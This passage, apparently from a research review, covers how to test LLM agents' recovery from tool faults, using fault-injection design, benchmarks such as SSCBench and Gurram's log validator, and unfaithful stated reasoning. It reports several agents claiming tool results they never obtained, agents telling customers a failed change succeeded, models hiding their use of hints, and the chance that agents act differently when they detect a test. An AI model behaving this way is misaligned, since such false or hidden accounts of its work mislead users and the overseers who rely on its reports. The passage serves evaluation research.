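| Files and conversation, with the note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without the note | 51.2% |
| Conversation and note, but not the files | 43.9% |

If the harness restores the conversation but not the files, it introduces a silent error, because the model loses its record of changes that are still in the workspace. Without a note explaining the rewind, the model may also repeat the mistake that led to it.

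The results may overstate the method's benefit, because Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and many of its tasks involve changes that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The tasks also notified agents when their work was wrong, so the experiment tests recovery from known failures more than the ability to notice them. The system also restores only files in the workspace, so it could not reverse a request to an outside service, such as the purchase of a second airline ticket.

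*DynaHarness* (2026) made a similar comparison with simulated robots. Two versions of a harness used the same models and library of movements. After a failure, the full version could make a new plan, substitute another movement or add a recovery step. The reduced version could only retry the step or rerun the same plan, although it could still plan its next step after a success. Over the same 800 episodes, the full version succeeded in 74.0% and the reduced version in 63.9%.

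Removing seven ordinary skills for handling objects lowered the success rate to 16.6%, while removing the special recovery movements and the harness's interventions lowered it by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. The gain therefore didn't come mainly from the recovery movements. In one episode, the harness blocked an attempt to push a plate because the robot's gripper was too narrow, so the robot picked the plate up and carried it instead. To switch methods like this, an agent needs both a rule that makes it try something else and a second method that works.

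The simulator gave the harness exact positions and signalled when the task was complete, so problems were easier to detect than they would be for most real robots. A harness can also lower the success rate. With an early version, the robot succeeded in 13.9% of episodes, compared with 17.1% for its movement model without the harness.

### How training can copy a workflow without its recovery

The model's ability to handle errors comes largely from training. One common method is imitation, in which developers collect runs from a person or a stronger model and train the new model to reproduce them. They often keep only successful runs. Some of these include an error and its repair, but many contain no errors, so the new model gets few examples of how to handle them.

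Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who study machine learning, showed in 2010 how small deviations can compound as a result. Suppose that a run has T steps, and that in the situations found in the teacher's runs, the new agent chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, it stays in situations that the teacher also met, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. After that, it may be in a situation that no example covered. In the worst case, every step from t to the end goes wrong, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

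```
expected wrong steps  ≤  sum over t = 1 to T of  ε × (T − t + 1)
                      =  ε × T × (T + 1) / 2
                      ≤  ε × T²
```

If the agent errs 1% of the time, the sum is 2.1 wrong steps for a run of 20 steps and 8.2 for a run of 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. An agent that recovered immediately after every mistake would average only ε × T wrong steps (the error rate times the number of steps), or 0.2 and 0.4, so doubling the length would only double them.

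The formula describes the worst case, and a language model has usually learned something about errors before it imitates a tool-using agent. But a tool failure, like a mistake by the agent, can lead to a situation outside the examples, even if every action so far was right. Training on clean runs shapes how the agent acts when nothing has gone wrong, while its behaviour after a fault depends on what the model had learned before. Two agents trained this way could closely match their teacher while the tools work, but differ from it and from each other when a tool fails.

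Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, tried to supply the missing examples. They injected failures into recorded runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-using tasks. They then cut each run at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. The training gave extra weight to the recovery steps. They also added a lookup to the harness. When the trained agent meets an error, the harness finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies its recovery.

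The table gives the percentage of failures from which each agent recovered. The second column shows agents trained on ToolBench's successful runs.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on successes | PALADIN without the lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
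| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Gemma and Qwen show the pattern the theory predicts. Training on successful runs raised Gemma's task completion rate from 23.6% to 57.4%, but its recovery rate rose only 9 points. Qwen's completion rate rose from 37.5% to 60.4%, while its recovery rate fell slightly. Llama doesn't fit the pattern, because training on successful runs also more than doubled its recovery rate.

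Removing the lookup separates what the model learned from what the harness supplied. Without it, the recovery rates of Gemma, Qwen and AM-Thinking were still about 30 to 40 points higher than after training on successes alone. Llama's was no higher, so the lookup accounts for all of Llama's advantage. In a harness without the lookup, the trained Llama model would lose most of its apparent reliability.

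These rates probably overstate how well the agents would do with real tools. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected strategies. An agent that had learned GPT-5's way of recovering might therefore score better than one that solved the problem differently. The paper also gives two different figures for how often the full system completed tasks with Gemma, 78.4% and 87.4%.

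A model can also learn habits that work only in the harness it trained with. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested programming models in four harnesses. One model, fine-tuned on runs recorded in OpenHands, solved 52.6% of tasks there and 37.6% in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness. It solved 8.4% in OpenCode, which couldn't read the format of its tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. The base model had scored 29.0%, 8.0% and 18.4% in the same three harnesses, so the training improved the score in the first two but more than halved it in OpenCode.

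Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to planning habits, including when an agent replans after a failure. They also argue that base models' scores vary less between harnesses than fine-tuned models' scores do, which is true in percentage points but not always in proportion. The base model's score was almost three quarters lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, while the fine-tuned model's was less than a third lower.

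Fan and colleagues saw a related failure in a 30-billion-parameter model. When they removed its file and search tools and left only a command line, the model kept calling the missing tools. Two thirds of its Terminal-Bench runs without the tools ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Larger models from the same family could do the same work with ordinary commands, and the largest did better without the extra tools.

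*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) varied the harness during training. In a text-based simulation, its agents did household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. The minimal harness gave a one-line description of each tool and returned only the result of each action. A more informative one also listed the tools the agent could use at that moment. The most informative added fuller descriptions and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

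After training, they changed the tools without changing what the agent could do. A mild change renamed every tool, so "Go" became "NavigateTo". A stronger one also merged 13 tools into 5, so going to a drawer, opening it and closing it became three settings of a single tool. A call in the old format returned the message "Invalid tool format". The agent's trained habit therefore now caused loud faults, and the agent had to use the new tool descriptions to correct itself.

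On the original tools, agents trained in the minimal harness did about as well as those trained with more information. When the tools were merged, the minimal-harness agents' performance dropped sharply, while agents trained in the informative harnesses adapted much better. The training methods that Kim and colleagues discuss are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what leads to success, so the drop can't be a simple case of compounding errors in imitation. Perhaps the minimal harness encouraged the model to memorise the calls, while the informative ones encouraged it to read which tools were available.

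The informative harnesses also gave the agents more help during the test, which complicates the comparison. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by training agents in a less informative harness and adding the extra information after training. These agents still did worse than those that had the information throughout training. The simulator also supplied the list of usable tools, and a developer working with real services might have no equally reliable source.

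## Designing a test that tells two agents apart

To show that two agents follow different rules, a tester must disturb something that only one of the rules depends on. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should study AI agents in this way, as behavioural scientists study people and animals. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. The result alone doesn't show how either would behave in a different negotiation. Experiments on rats and walking robots show how a well-chosen disturbance can reveal such a difference, and what can go wrong.

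### Pressing a lever for food or from habit

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or from habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested which by changing the value of the food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group.

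*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains why such tests withhold the food. Since the rat never gets the disliked food by pressing, it can't learn during the test that pressing now has a bad result. So when it presses less, it must be because it already associates the lever with that food. The control group had also acquired an aversion, so a general effect of the procedure can't explain the difference between the groups. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

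A rat that pressed a lever from habit would keep pressing after it developed an aversion to the food, even though it would refuse the food if offered. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams was the first to find this in rats after extended training, while moderately trained rats still responded to the change in the food's value. Both kinds of rat press the lever while the food is good, so an observer can tell them apart only after they develop the aversion.

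The amount of training is not a reliable substitute for the test. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit in one procedure, but that rats in another still had no habit after roughly 1,054. There, a tone signalled that food was available, but the rats earned food during only half of the tones. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) also reports that rats kept responding to the food's value after long training when their reward depended on the number of presses.

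The test can also give a wrong answer if the disturbance fails. In several experiments, people learned to press keys for snacks, then ate one snack until they were supposedly tired of it. Many kept pressing for that snack, and some researchers concluded that they had formed a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the food. They repeated the experiment with 107 people, using money instead of snacks, so that pressing for the devalued reward meant losing money. Far fewer people showed habit-like behaviour, and the devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who did.

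The earlier researchers had checked that people liked the food less on average, but an average can fall even if many individuals are unaffected. For the same reason, someone testing an agent should check in every run that the fault reached the agent and changed something relevant to the task.

### Walking without sensors

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared learned walking controllers with a much simpler program. The learned controllers read the robot's sensors and choose each movement accordingly. The simple program moves each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm:

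```
target position of joint i at time t  =  a_i × sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i
```

Here *a* sets the size of the movement, *b* its centre and *φ* its timing relative to the other joints. The phase *θ* advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. The formula uses no sensor readings, so this is open-loop control, and a computer can calculate every target position in advance.

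On five simulated bodies, the open-loop program performed about as well as PPO, a common learning method whose controllers had about 800 times as many parameters. It performed worse than SAC, the best of the learning methods. Raffin and colleagues then added noise to one sensor, set it to zero, or fixed it at a large value. All the learned controllers got worse, SAC's rapidly, while the open-loop program was unaffected because it used no sensors. Random pushes did affect it, so its advantage was limited to sensor faults.

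When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the sensor and coped better with the noise. Apparently the robot could walk well without the sensor, though the original controller had come to depend on it.

An agent that checks its work can catch more errors, but a faulty check can mislead it. Agent C in the flight-changing example reads the reservation after every update. If that read returns an old copy, C tells the customer that a successful change has not gone through, while agent A, which never rereads, gives the right answer. A test of an agent like C should therefore include faults in the checks.

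### A procedure for comparing two agents

Suppose a tester suspects that one agent checks the record an update returns, and that another looks only at the status. The comparison could go as follows:

1. State the suspected difference as a prediction about actions. "This agent is more careful" is too vague. "After a 'success' status with an unchanged record, this agent will read the reservation again and the other will not" is specific enough.
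2. Choose a fault on which the two rules disagree. An explicit refusal would be useless here, because both agents would report it.
3. Run the task up to the update call, then save the conversation, the harness's variables and the state of every service. Start all the test runs from this copy.
4. Return "success" with an unchanged record in half of the runs, and the true reply in the other half.
5. Check the logs to make sure that the fault reached the agent each time.
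6. Repeat both conditions many times with each agent.
7. Compare each agent's results after the fault with its own results in the clean runs.

The shared starting point matters because an agent's earlier actions otherwise affect which faults it encounters. Kraishan let agents work from the start of each task, and timeouts occurred in 99% of the intended runs. Faults tied to a particular tool occurred in only 71% to 74%, because some agents never called the tool. An agent that calls a tool only on easy tasks will encounter that tool's faults only on those tasks, and so appear better at recovering. Starting every run just after the call removes this bias.

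A shared history may contain reasoning that one of the agents would not have written. To check for this effect, the tester can record half of the histories with each agent and see whether the result depends on which agent produced the history. If the agents have different harnesses, the saved state also has to be translated from one harness to the other, which may lose information.

The tester must also decide where to inject the fault. To compare complete agents, the tester should put the fault in the service that the tool calls, so that each harness can retry, pass on the error or hide it as it normally would. To compare two models, the tester can put the same faulty text into each model's prompt. The second method would not detect a harness that silently repeats failed calls.

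The software that injects faults can have errors, so Kraishan ran a program to check it on every task before collecting data. The program confirmed that clean runs contained no injected faults and that each fault occurred exactly once, at or after the intended step. It also confirmed that wrong values had the right type (with rare exceptions) and left the service's records intact.

Another control corresponds to the rats' aversion to the free food. The tester can inject a harmless change, such as a short delay or an extra field in the reply. If an agent reads the reservation again after any unusual reply, it is not responding specifically to the wrong record, and the tester can learn this without asking the agent to explain itself.

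### Why one clean run is not enough

The final state of a single run without a fault is not a reliable standard for judging runs with one. In Kraishan's results, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Judged against a single fault-free run, even a fault with no effect would therefore seem to cause a failure in 36.7% of runs.

After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched the clean run. That differs by only 3.7 percentage points from the rate at which two clean runs match each other, and the difference could be chance. A tester who expected every unaffected run to match would conclude that the timeout had affected the other 40.4% of runs.

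The problem is worse when comparing agents, because some vary more between runs than others. The match rate between clean runs was 84.4% for the Claude instruct model, but 41.7% for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen reasoning model. Even if the fault were harmless, this method would give Claude a "recovery" rate about 43 points higher than DeepSeek's.

A low match rate can occur even when few runs went wrong. If an agent ends in one state 76% of the time and in another 24% of the time, two runs match with probability 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. Both states may be acceptable, for example if the task lets the agent choose a file name. Where possible, a grader should check whether the final state meets the task's requirements. Otherwise, the tester needs enough clean runs to estimate how often each final state occurs.

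Each agent also needs its own runs without faults, because one may be better at the task. If one agent falls from 95% success to 80% under a fault and another falls from 82% to 80%, both end with the same score, but the first has lost 15 points and the second has lost two.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose two agents each succeed in 95% of clean runs. In ordinary use, 2% of runs meet a fault. The careful agent then succeeds 80% of the time and the hasty agent 20% of the time. Their overall success rates are

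```
careful:  0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.80  =  0.947
hasty:    0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20  =  0.935
```

The difference of 60 points under a fault has shrunk to 1.2 points, within the 2% limit given by the formula 1 − (1 − e)^T earlier. A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed per agent, where p and q are the two success rates:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²
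```

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good (a two-sided test). The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. These are the results for the example, and for a milder case in which the hasty agent succeeds 60% of the time after a fault:

| Success after a fault | Runs per agent in ordinary use | Runs per agent with a fault in every run |
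|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | About 6,000 | About 7 |
| 80% and 60% | About 51,000 | About 80 |

In the first row, injecting the fault makes the difference 50 times as large. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so this alone would reduce it by a factor of 2,500. But success rates near 50% vary more by chance than rates near 95%, so the actual reduction is by a factor of almost 900.

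The approximation is poor for samples as small as seven. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly, needs 12 runs per agent for the same 80% chance of detection. With seven runs per agent, it would detect the difference less than half the time.

The figure of 6,000 can understate how useful ordinary logs are. If the log marks every fault, an evaluator can discard the clean runs and compare only those with faults. Collecting 12 faults at a rate of 2% takes about 600 runs per agent. But logs seldom mark quiet faults, and the two agents may have encountered natural faults at different points in different tasks, which makes the comparison less exact.

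Twelve repetitions from one saved point also give little information about other tasks. If runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, they give less information than as many runs on different tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, 12 repetitions give less information about the general success rate than two independent runs would. A small test can therefore show that two agents respond differently at one point in one task, but a claim about booking tasks in general needs a sample of booking tasks. For this reason, Kraishan's analysis treats the 24 tasks, rather than the individual runs, as independent.

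The result applies only to the fault that the tester injected. Raffin and colleagues' open-loop controller was immune to sensor noise but not to pushes. Similarly, an agent that handles a lost reply well may still accept a false record. If a small test finds no difference between two agents, that is weak evidence that they behave the same way, because a small test can easily miss behaviour that occurs only some of the time.

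### Whether the evidence came in time

Even a well-designed fault can leave the cause of a failure unclear. An agent that tells a customer their reservation was changed when it wasn't may have ignored the unchanged reservation, read it too late, or never looked at it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by recording when counterevidence reached the agent.

They require counterevidence to meet five conditions. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result, concern the same item, and concern the same state or request. The injected fault must not have altered it. It must also be enough to contradict the false claim when combined with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, without relying on information known only to the tester.

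These conditions exclude some results that look relevant. Suppose a shop's tool gives the wrong option for an item in an order. The product catalogue lists the correct options, but the agent can't use them to identify the error until it knows which catalogue entry matches the item. A tester who counted every visit to the catalogue as counterevidence would wrongly conclude that some agents had ignored evidence of the error.

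He and colleagues used simulated airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers under a company's rules. They injected four quiet faults:

- a return date earlier than the outbound flight
- a wrong payment category
- a wrong option for an ordered item
- a reservation update that reports "success" but changes nothing

They prepared 30 cases of each fault. For every case, they first showed that an agent with ordinary permissions could obtain the counterevidence before it used the false information. So if an agent never saw the evidence, it was because of the steps it took. They tested five models, introducing faults only into tasks that the model had already solved without one. They ran each case three times on three of the models and once on the other two, for a total of 1,191 runs with a fault.

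In each run, He and colleagues located the point when the text available to the model first contains all the counterevidence, and the first use of the affected fact, meaning the first message or tool call that depends on it. An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false claim as true, for example by telling a customer that the flight has changed. Checking a doubtful value does not count.

For the date and payment faults, the evidence against the error came in the same reply as the error itself, so agents always received it before they first used the error. They still adopted the impossible date in all 149 runs analysed and the wrong payment category in 89 of 150.

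The false "success" depended much more on what the agents did next, because they had to read the reservation again to discover that nothing had changed. The table shows when each model saw the unchanged reservation in the first run of each case.

| Model | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
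| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro both adopted the false success in every run, so comparing adoption rates would not distinguish them. But Terra usually read the reservation after telling the customer that the change had worked, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it. Terra's developers might solve most of the problem by having it check before it replies, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro would first need something to prompt it to check. Neither remedy would help with the impossible return date, which every model accepted even though it already had the evidence.

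Across the five models, agents adopted the false success in 101 of 141 runs. They never saw the counterevidence in 57 of these runs, saw it only after first use in 27, and saw it before first use in 17. A claim that agents ignored evidence they had seen in time to avoid the error would therefore apply only to the last 17. At least 13 of those came from DeepSeek Flash, so they are better evidence about that model than about agents in general.

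The table shows that agents saw the unchanged reservation in time in 57 runs and adopted the false success in those 17, or 30%. They adopted it in all of the other 84 runs. This doesn't prove that early evidence prevented the error, because the agent decides when to look, and a model that looks early may be more careful in other ways. An agent that reports on the change before looking also has little reason to report anything but success.

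An experiment with the interface gives better evidence that looking at the evidence matters. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, agents read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61. The number of runs in which they did so before first use fell from 54 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The cue could have affected the agents in other ways, and He and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of seeing the evidence earlier. But the result shows that a small change in the interface can alter how often an agent is misled by the same fault.

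Timing sometimes varied between runs of the same model on the same case. Of the 89 model-and-case combinations that He and colleagues could compare across repetitions, 11 changed timing category. A tester therefore has to record the order of events in every run and can't assign one category to the whole case.

The final message can also hide the order of events. Of the 27 runs where agents saw the unchanged reservation only after claiming success, 26 ended with the agent no longer making that claim. Of the 17 where agents saw it beforehand and claimed success anyway, 14 ended with the claim still standing. Graders who read only the last message would conclude that most of the late checkers had recovered. But if the customer booked a hotel before the agent corrected its claim, the correction does not cancel the booking. He and colleagues recommend scoring separately whether the agent avoided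 the error, later corrected its claim, and repaired any damage.

### Finding these events automatically

Reading thousands of trajectories by hand is slow, so He and colleagues tested whether automated methods could do it. Three people independently labelled 120 runs that contained a fault, and a fourth settled disagreements. He and colleagues then tested whether several programs and language-model judges could identify the runs in which the agent had adopted the fault. They also tested most of these methods on finding the step where the agent first relied on it.

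A language-model judge given the run, the tools and the company's rules had an F1 score of 0.64 for adoption. (F1 combines the share of adopted runs that a method finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Adding a description of the injected fault and the evidence against it raised the score to 0.82, the best result on the full set. But agents had adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs, so labelling every run "adopted" would have scored 0.85.

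The judges' main mistake was to confuse the presence of a fault with reliance on it. The better-informed judge ruled on 20 of the runs in which the agent had resisted the fault, and wrongly marked the fault as adopted in 16 of them. In a comparison of two agents, this mistake would penalise the more careful one, because it would resist the fault in more runs.

Finding the right step was harder. The best method identified the exact step in 45 of 88 runs, or 51%. A program that looked for violations of patterns in the clean data was within one step about half the time but never exactly right. An error of one step can change the conclusion, since it may place the agent's claim before the evidence when the claim came after.

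Performance also depended on whether the agent had seen counterevidence. One method recognised at least 90% of adopted runs when counterevidence appeared somewhere in the trajectory, but only 9% when it never appeared. On the false updates, such a method would tend to miss the failures of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which never checked, and catch those of a model like Terra, which checked too late.

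He and colleagues' own measurements used detailed rules for each fault. These measurements agreed with the human labels on adoption in 111 of the 120 runs and on the timing category in 66 of the 70 runs where it applied. Automatic scoring can therefore work when the tester knows exactly which fault to look for, as a tester who injected the fault does. Someone searching ordinary logs for unknown faults usually lacks that information.

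### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

Researchers choose faults that they can control and score, so they can easily leave out some real ones. SSCBench includes only faults that the agent could have refuted in time. This suits a study of whether agents use evidence, but it excludes errors that no available tool can expose. Its adoption rates therefore can't show what share of all real faults agents would catch.

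How long a fault lasts also matters. The faults in Kraishan's test each occurred once, and later calls worked normally, but a real outage may last for hours and affect several tools at once. If two tools read from the same outdated copy of a database, an agent that compares them will find they agree. SSCBench excludes such cases because it requires evidence that is independent of the fault, though they may be the hardest failures to detect.

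A realistic fault can still be too rare to matter. To estimate how two agents would differ in real use, an evaluator can multiply the difference under each fault by the share of runs that fault affects, then add the results. In the example above, the overall difference of 1.2 points would shrink to 0.006 points if the fault affected only one run in 10,000. The injection experiment measures the difference under each fault, but the frequency has to come from records of real use, which often miss quiet faults.

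A simulator can also lack the disturbance that matters most. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and the open-loop program in simulation, then tried both on a cat-sized robot with four legs:

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Open-loop program | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which worked in the simulator but made the real robot move jerkily. The simulator did not model how the motors respond. A tester who injected only sensor faults would have missed this weakness, which appeared without any fault. SAC might have done better with training methods designed for transfer to a real robot, which Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out.

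Testers can make injected faults more realistic by copying failures from production logs, including their timing, duration and effects on other tools. They can then replay each failure from a saved point. This works well for explicit errors, but it covers only the quiet faults that somebody eventually noticed, so it probably omits the most convincing ones.

The agent might also recognise that it is in a test. Kraishan's instructions did not mention the experiment, but other clues can give a test away, such as invented customer names or an implausible value. In rare cases, Kraishan's software replaced an empty result with a placeholder, which could also be a clue. An agent that suspected a test might check more carefully than usual, or it might take less care because it believed no real customer would suffer. Neither Kraishan nor He and colleagues report measuring this, so their results don't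 show whether it happened or whether it would raise or lower the scores.

The habit experiments show that people's beliefs about a test can affect how they behave in it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that participants may keep pressing for a food they no longer want because they know nobody will make them eat it. Others may think collecting more food counts as doing better. In both cases, the experimenter would mistake a sensible response to the experiment for a habit.

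Giving two agents the same test doesn't remove this problem, because one may recognise tests more often than the other. A tester can check for this by replaying a real failure from its original history and comparing the agent's response with what it did at the time. This takes enough cases to allow for random variation. The tester can also ask a separate model to sort real tool results from injected ones. If that model does better than chance, the injected results contain clues that the agents could also use.

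## What code, logs, stated reasoning and model internals reveal

A fault test shows what an agent does after a particular fault, but not which rule produced the behaviour. Evaluators can also look for the rule in the agent's code, logs, stated reasoning and model internals.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | How the program handles errors, timeouts and retries | What the model does with an error it receives | The developer, or anyone if the code is public |
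| Log | Which calls ran, with which arguments and results | Whether the model noticed something that it didn't act on | Whoever runs the harness |
| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | Whether those words affected the action | Whoever runs the harness, unless the model's provider hides or summarises the reasoning |
| Model internals | Whether the model holds information about an error | Whether the model uses that information | The model's developer, or anyone if the weights are public |

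### What the harness code settles

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents in a harness with an important flaw. In each turn, the model could write an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai, or a line beginning "Final Answer:". Nothing made the model stop writing after an action, so a reply could contain both. When that happened, the program took the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. The code therefore shows that an agent could report the weather without looking it up.

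In one experiment, agents with proprietary models finished 469 runs without executing a tool. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same reply.

The code can't show how often a given model will answer without running a tool, or what it will write when it does. The share of runs in which an agent reported a tool result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, as counted by a rule that probably misses some cases. According to a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3 claimed a result in 24 of the 28 runs in which it ran no tool, and GPT-4o-mini in 29 of 120, although the harness treated the two models identically.

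A second flaw is visible in the code. The prompt named the tools but didn't list their parameters, so models had to guess them, for example writing "duration" where a tool expected "duration_minutes". A reader of the code could predict that some calls would fail, but not how much this would lower accuracy. When Gurram added the missing information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without injected faults rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

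A reader also has to find all the relevant code. The payment library that Stripe describes retries failed requests automatically, so a harness with no retry rule could still send a request several times. Settings outside the program can change a time limit, and the service behind a tool may have its own rules, which the harness's developer can't read.

### What logs show about calls and claims

Many benchmarks score an agent by comparing its final answer with a stored reference text. In Gurram's benchmark, which simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, the references only described the tasks. "Weather analysis for Mumbai" doesn't say what the temperature should be. Gurram therefore wrote a program, the validator, that checks the log of each run for four things:

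- the agent ran every tool that the request required
- the calls that ran had the right arguments
- any records that the agent was supposed to change ended in the right state
- the values in the answer match the correct tool results

The validator can calculate what the agent should have seen because most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments. On 306 runs by Gemini-2.0-Flash, a method that looked for words from the reference text marked 63.4% of answers correct, while the validator marked 5.6% correct. The model ran no tool in 94% of these runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event.

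Human graders made similar mistakes because they saw the same references. The three graders agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the validator's in 18 of 85 runs. The recalculated tool results supported the validator in 16 of these and the graders in none, while two were ambiguous. Checking a log also requires a sound standard. The benchmark's own lists of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so the validator works out the correct calls from the request. Gurram developed the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data, so the validator may be less accurate on other data.

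The validator also measured how far one wrong argument spreads. Seven models attempted the same tasks with and without a fault, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs. In the run with the fault, software changed one argument in the model's first tool call before the call ran. It might replace London with Manchester, or move a date by 180 days. The new value was valid, so the tool raised no error.

| How the answers were scored | Wrong without the fault | Wrong with the fault | Change in points (95% interval) |
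|---|---|---|---|
| Validator, all pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Validator, at least one call ran and none was malformed | 26.3% | 71.0% | +44.7 (38.4 to 51.0) |
| Three language-model judges, all pairs | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 (−0.2 to 5.6) |

The second row better shows what happens once a wrong value gets through, because in many other runs the faulty call never happened. But Gurram selected those pairs by what happened in the run with the fault, so they may also involve easier tasks or more capable models. The judges saw only the reference text, marked most answers wrong in both conditions, and so missed nearly all of the effect.

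In 286 pairs, the agent was right without the fault and wrong with it. In 157 of these, the agent never made the call again with the correct argument. The log held both the call the model wrote and the call that ran, and in 152 of the 157 the model had written the correct arguments. If the log had held only the call that ran, it would have looked as if the model had written "Manchester" in its call.

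But the log can't show why the agents didn't repeat the call. They may have overlooked that the result was for the wrong city, or noticed and carried on. A program that watches only for errors doesn't help identify runs with a wrong argument. One rule, which ended a run at its second error, stopped 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

### What a model writes about its own checks

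An agent's written reasoning can suggest what rule it follows, which logs leave open, but the reasoning may not match what the agent does. An agent might write "The record still shows Tuesday, so I'll check again" and then not check, or it might correct an error without mentioning it.

*CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The monitor counts a "say-do gap" when the agent announces a change of strategy but repeats one of its last three actions. It rounds the position of each click to a coarse grid, so clicking the same button a few pixels further left usually counts as a repeat.

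Before tool-using agents became common, researchers already knew that a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt can steer a model's explanation, and Lanham and colleagues found that altering steps in the reasoning often leaves the answer unchanged. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints about the answer and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

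Models can also correct an error silently. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into models' reasoning about school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the user the right answer. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6% of cases. The result held on new problems the models could not have memorised, and when the original question was hidden so that the models had to work from the faulty reasoning.

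Models silently corrected their own mistakes much less often than inserted ones. When a model's reasoning on these school problems went wrong without interference, it gave the right answer about one time in ten or less. Models may easily recognise an inserted sum as wrong but lack the knowledge to notice a mistake they made themselves.

If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a problem, evaluators should be careful about concluding that the agent didn't notice it. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examines 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with altered instructions, context or tool results but had succeeded with the originals. The model's written reasoning never suggested that the input might have been altered. The failures show that the agent didn't successfully act on any suspicion, but the model may still have had information about the problem. *When to Intervene?* (2026) partly avoids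 this difficulty by accepting either an explicit acknowledgement or a targeted correction as evidence that an agent recognised an error.

A model may also settle on an action before its written reasoning states the choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. In the median case, its preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed to a direction in writing. In all but one of these, its preference had settled earlier, usually by hundreds of tokens.

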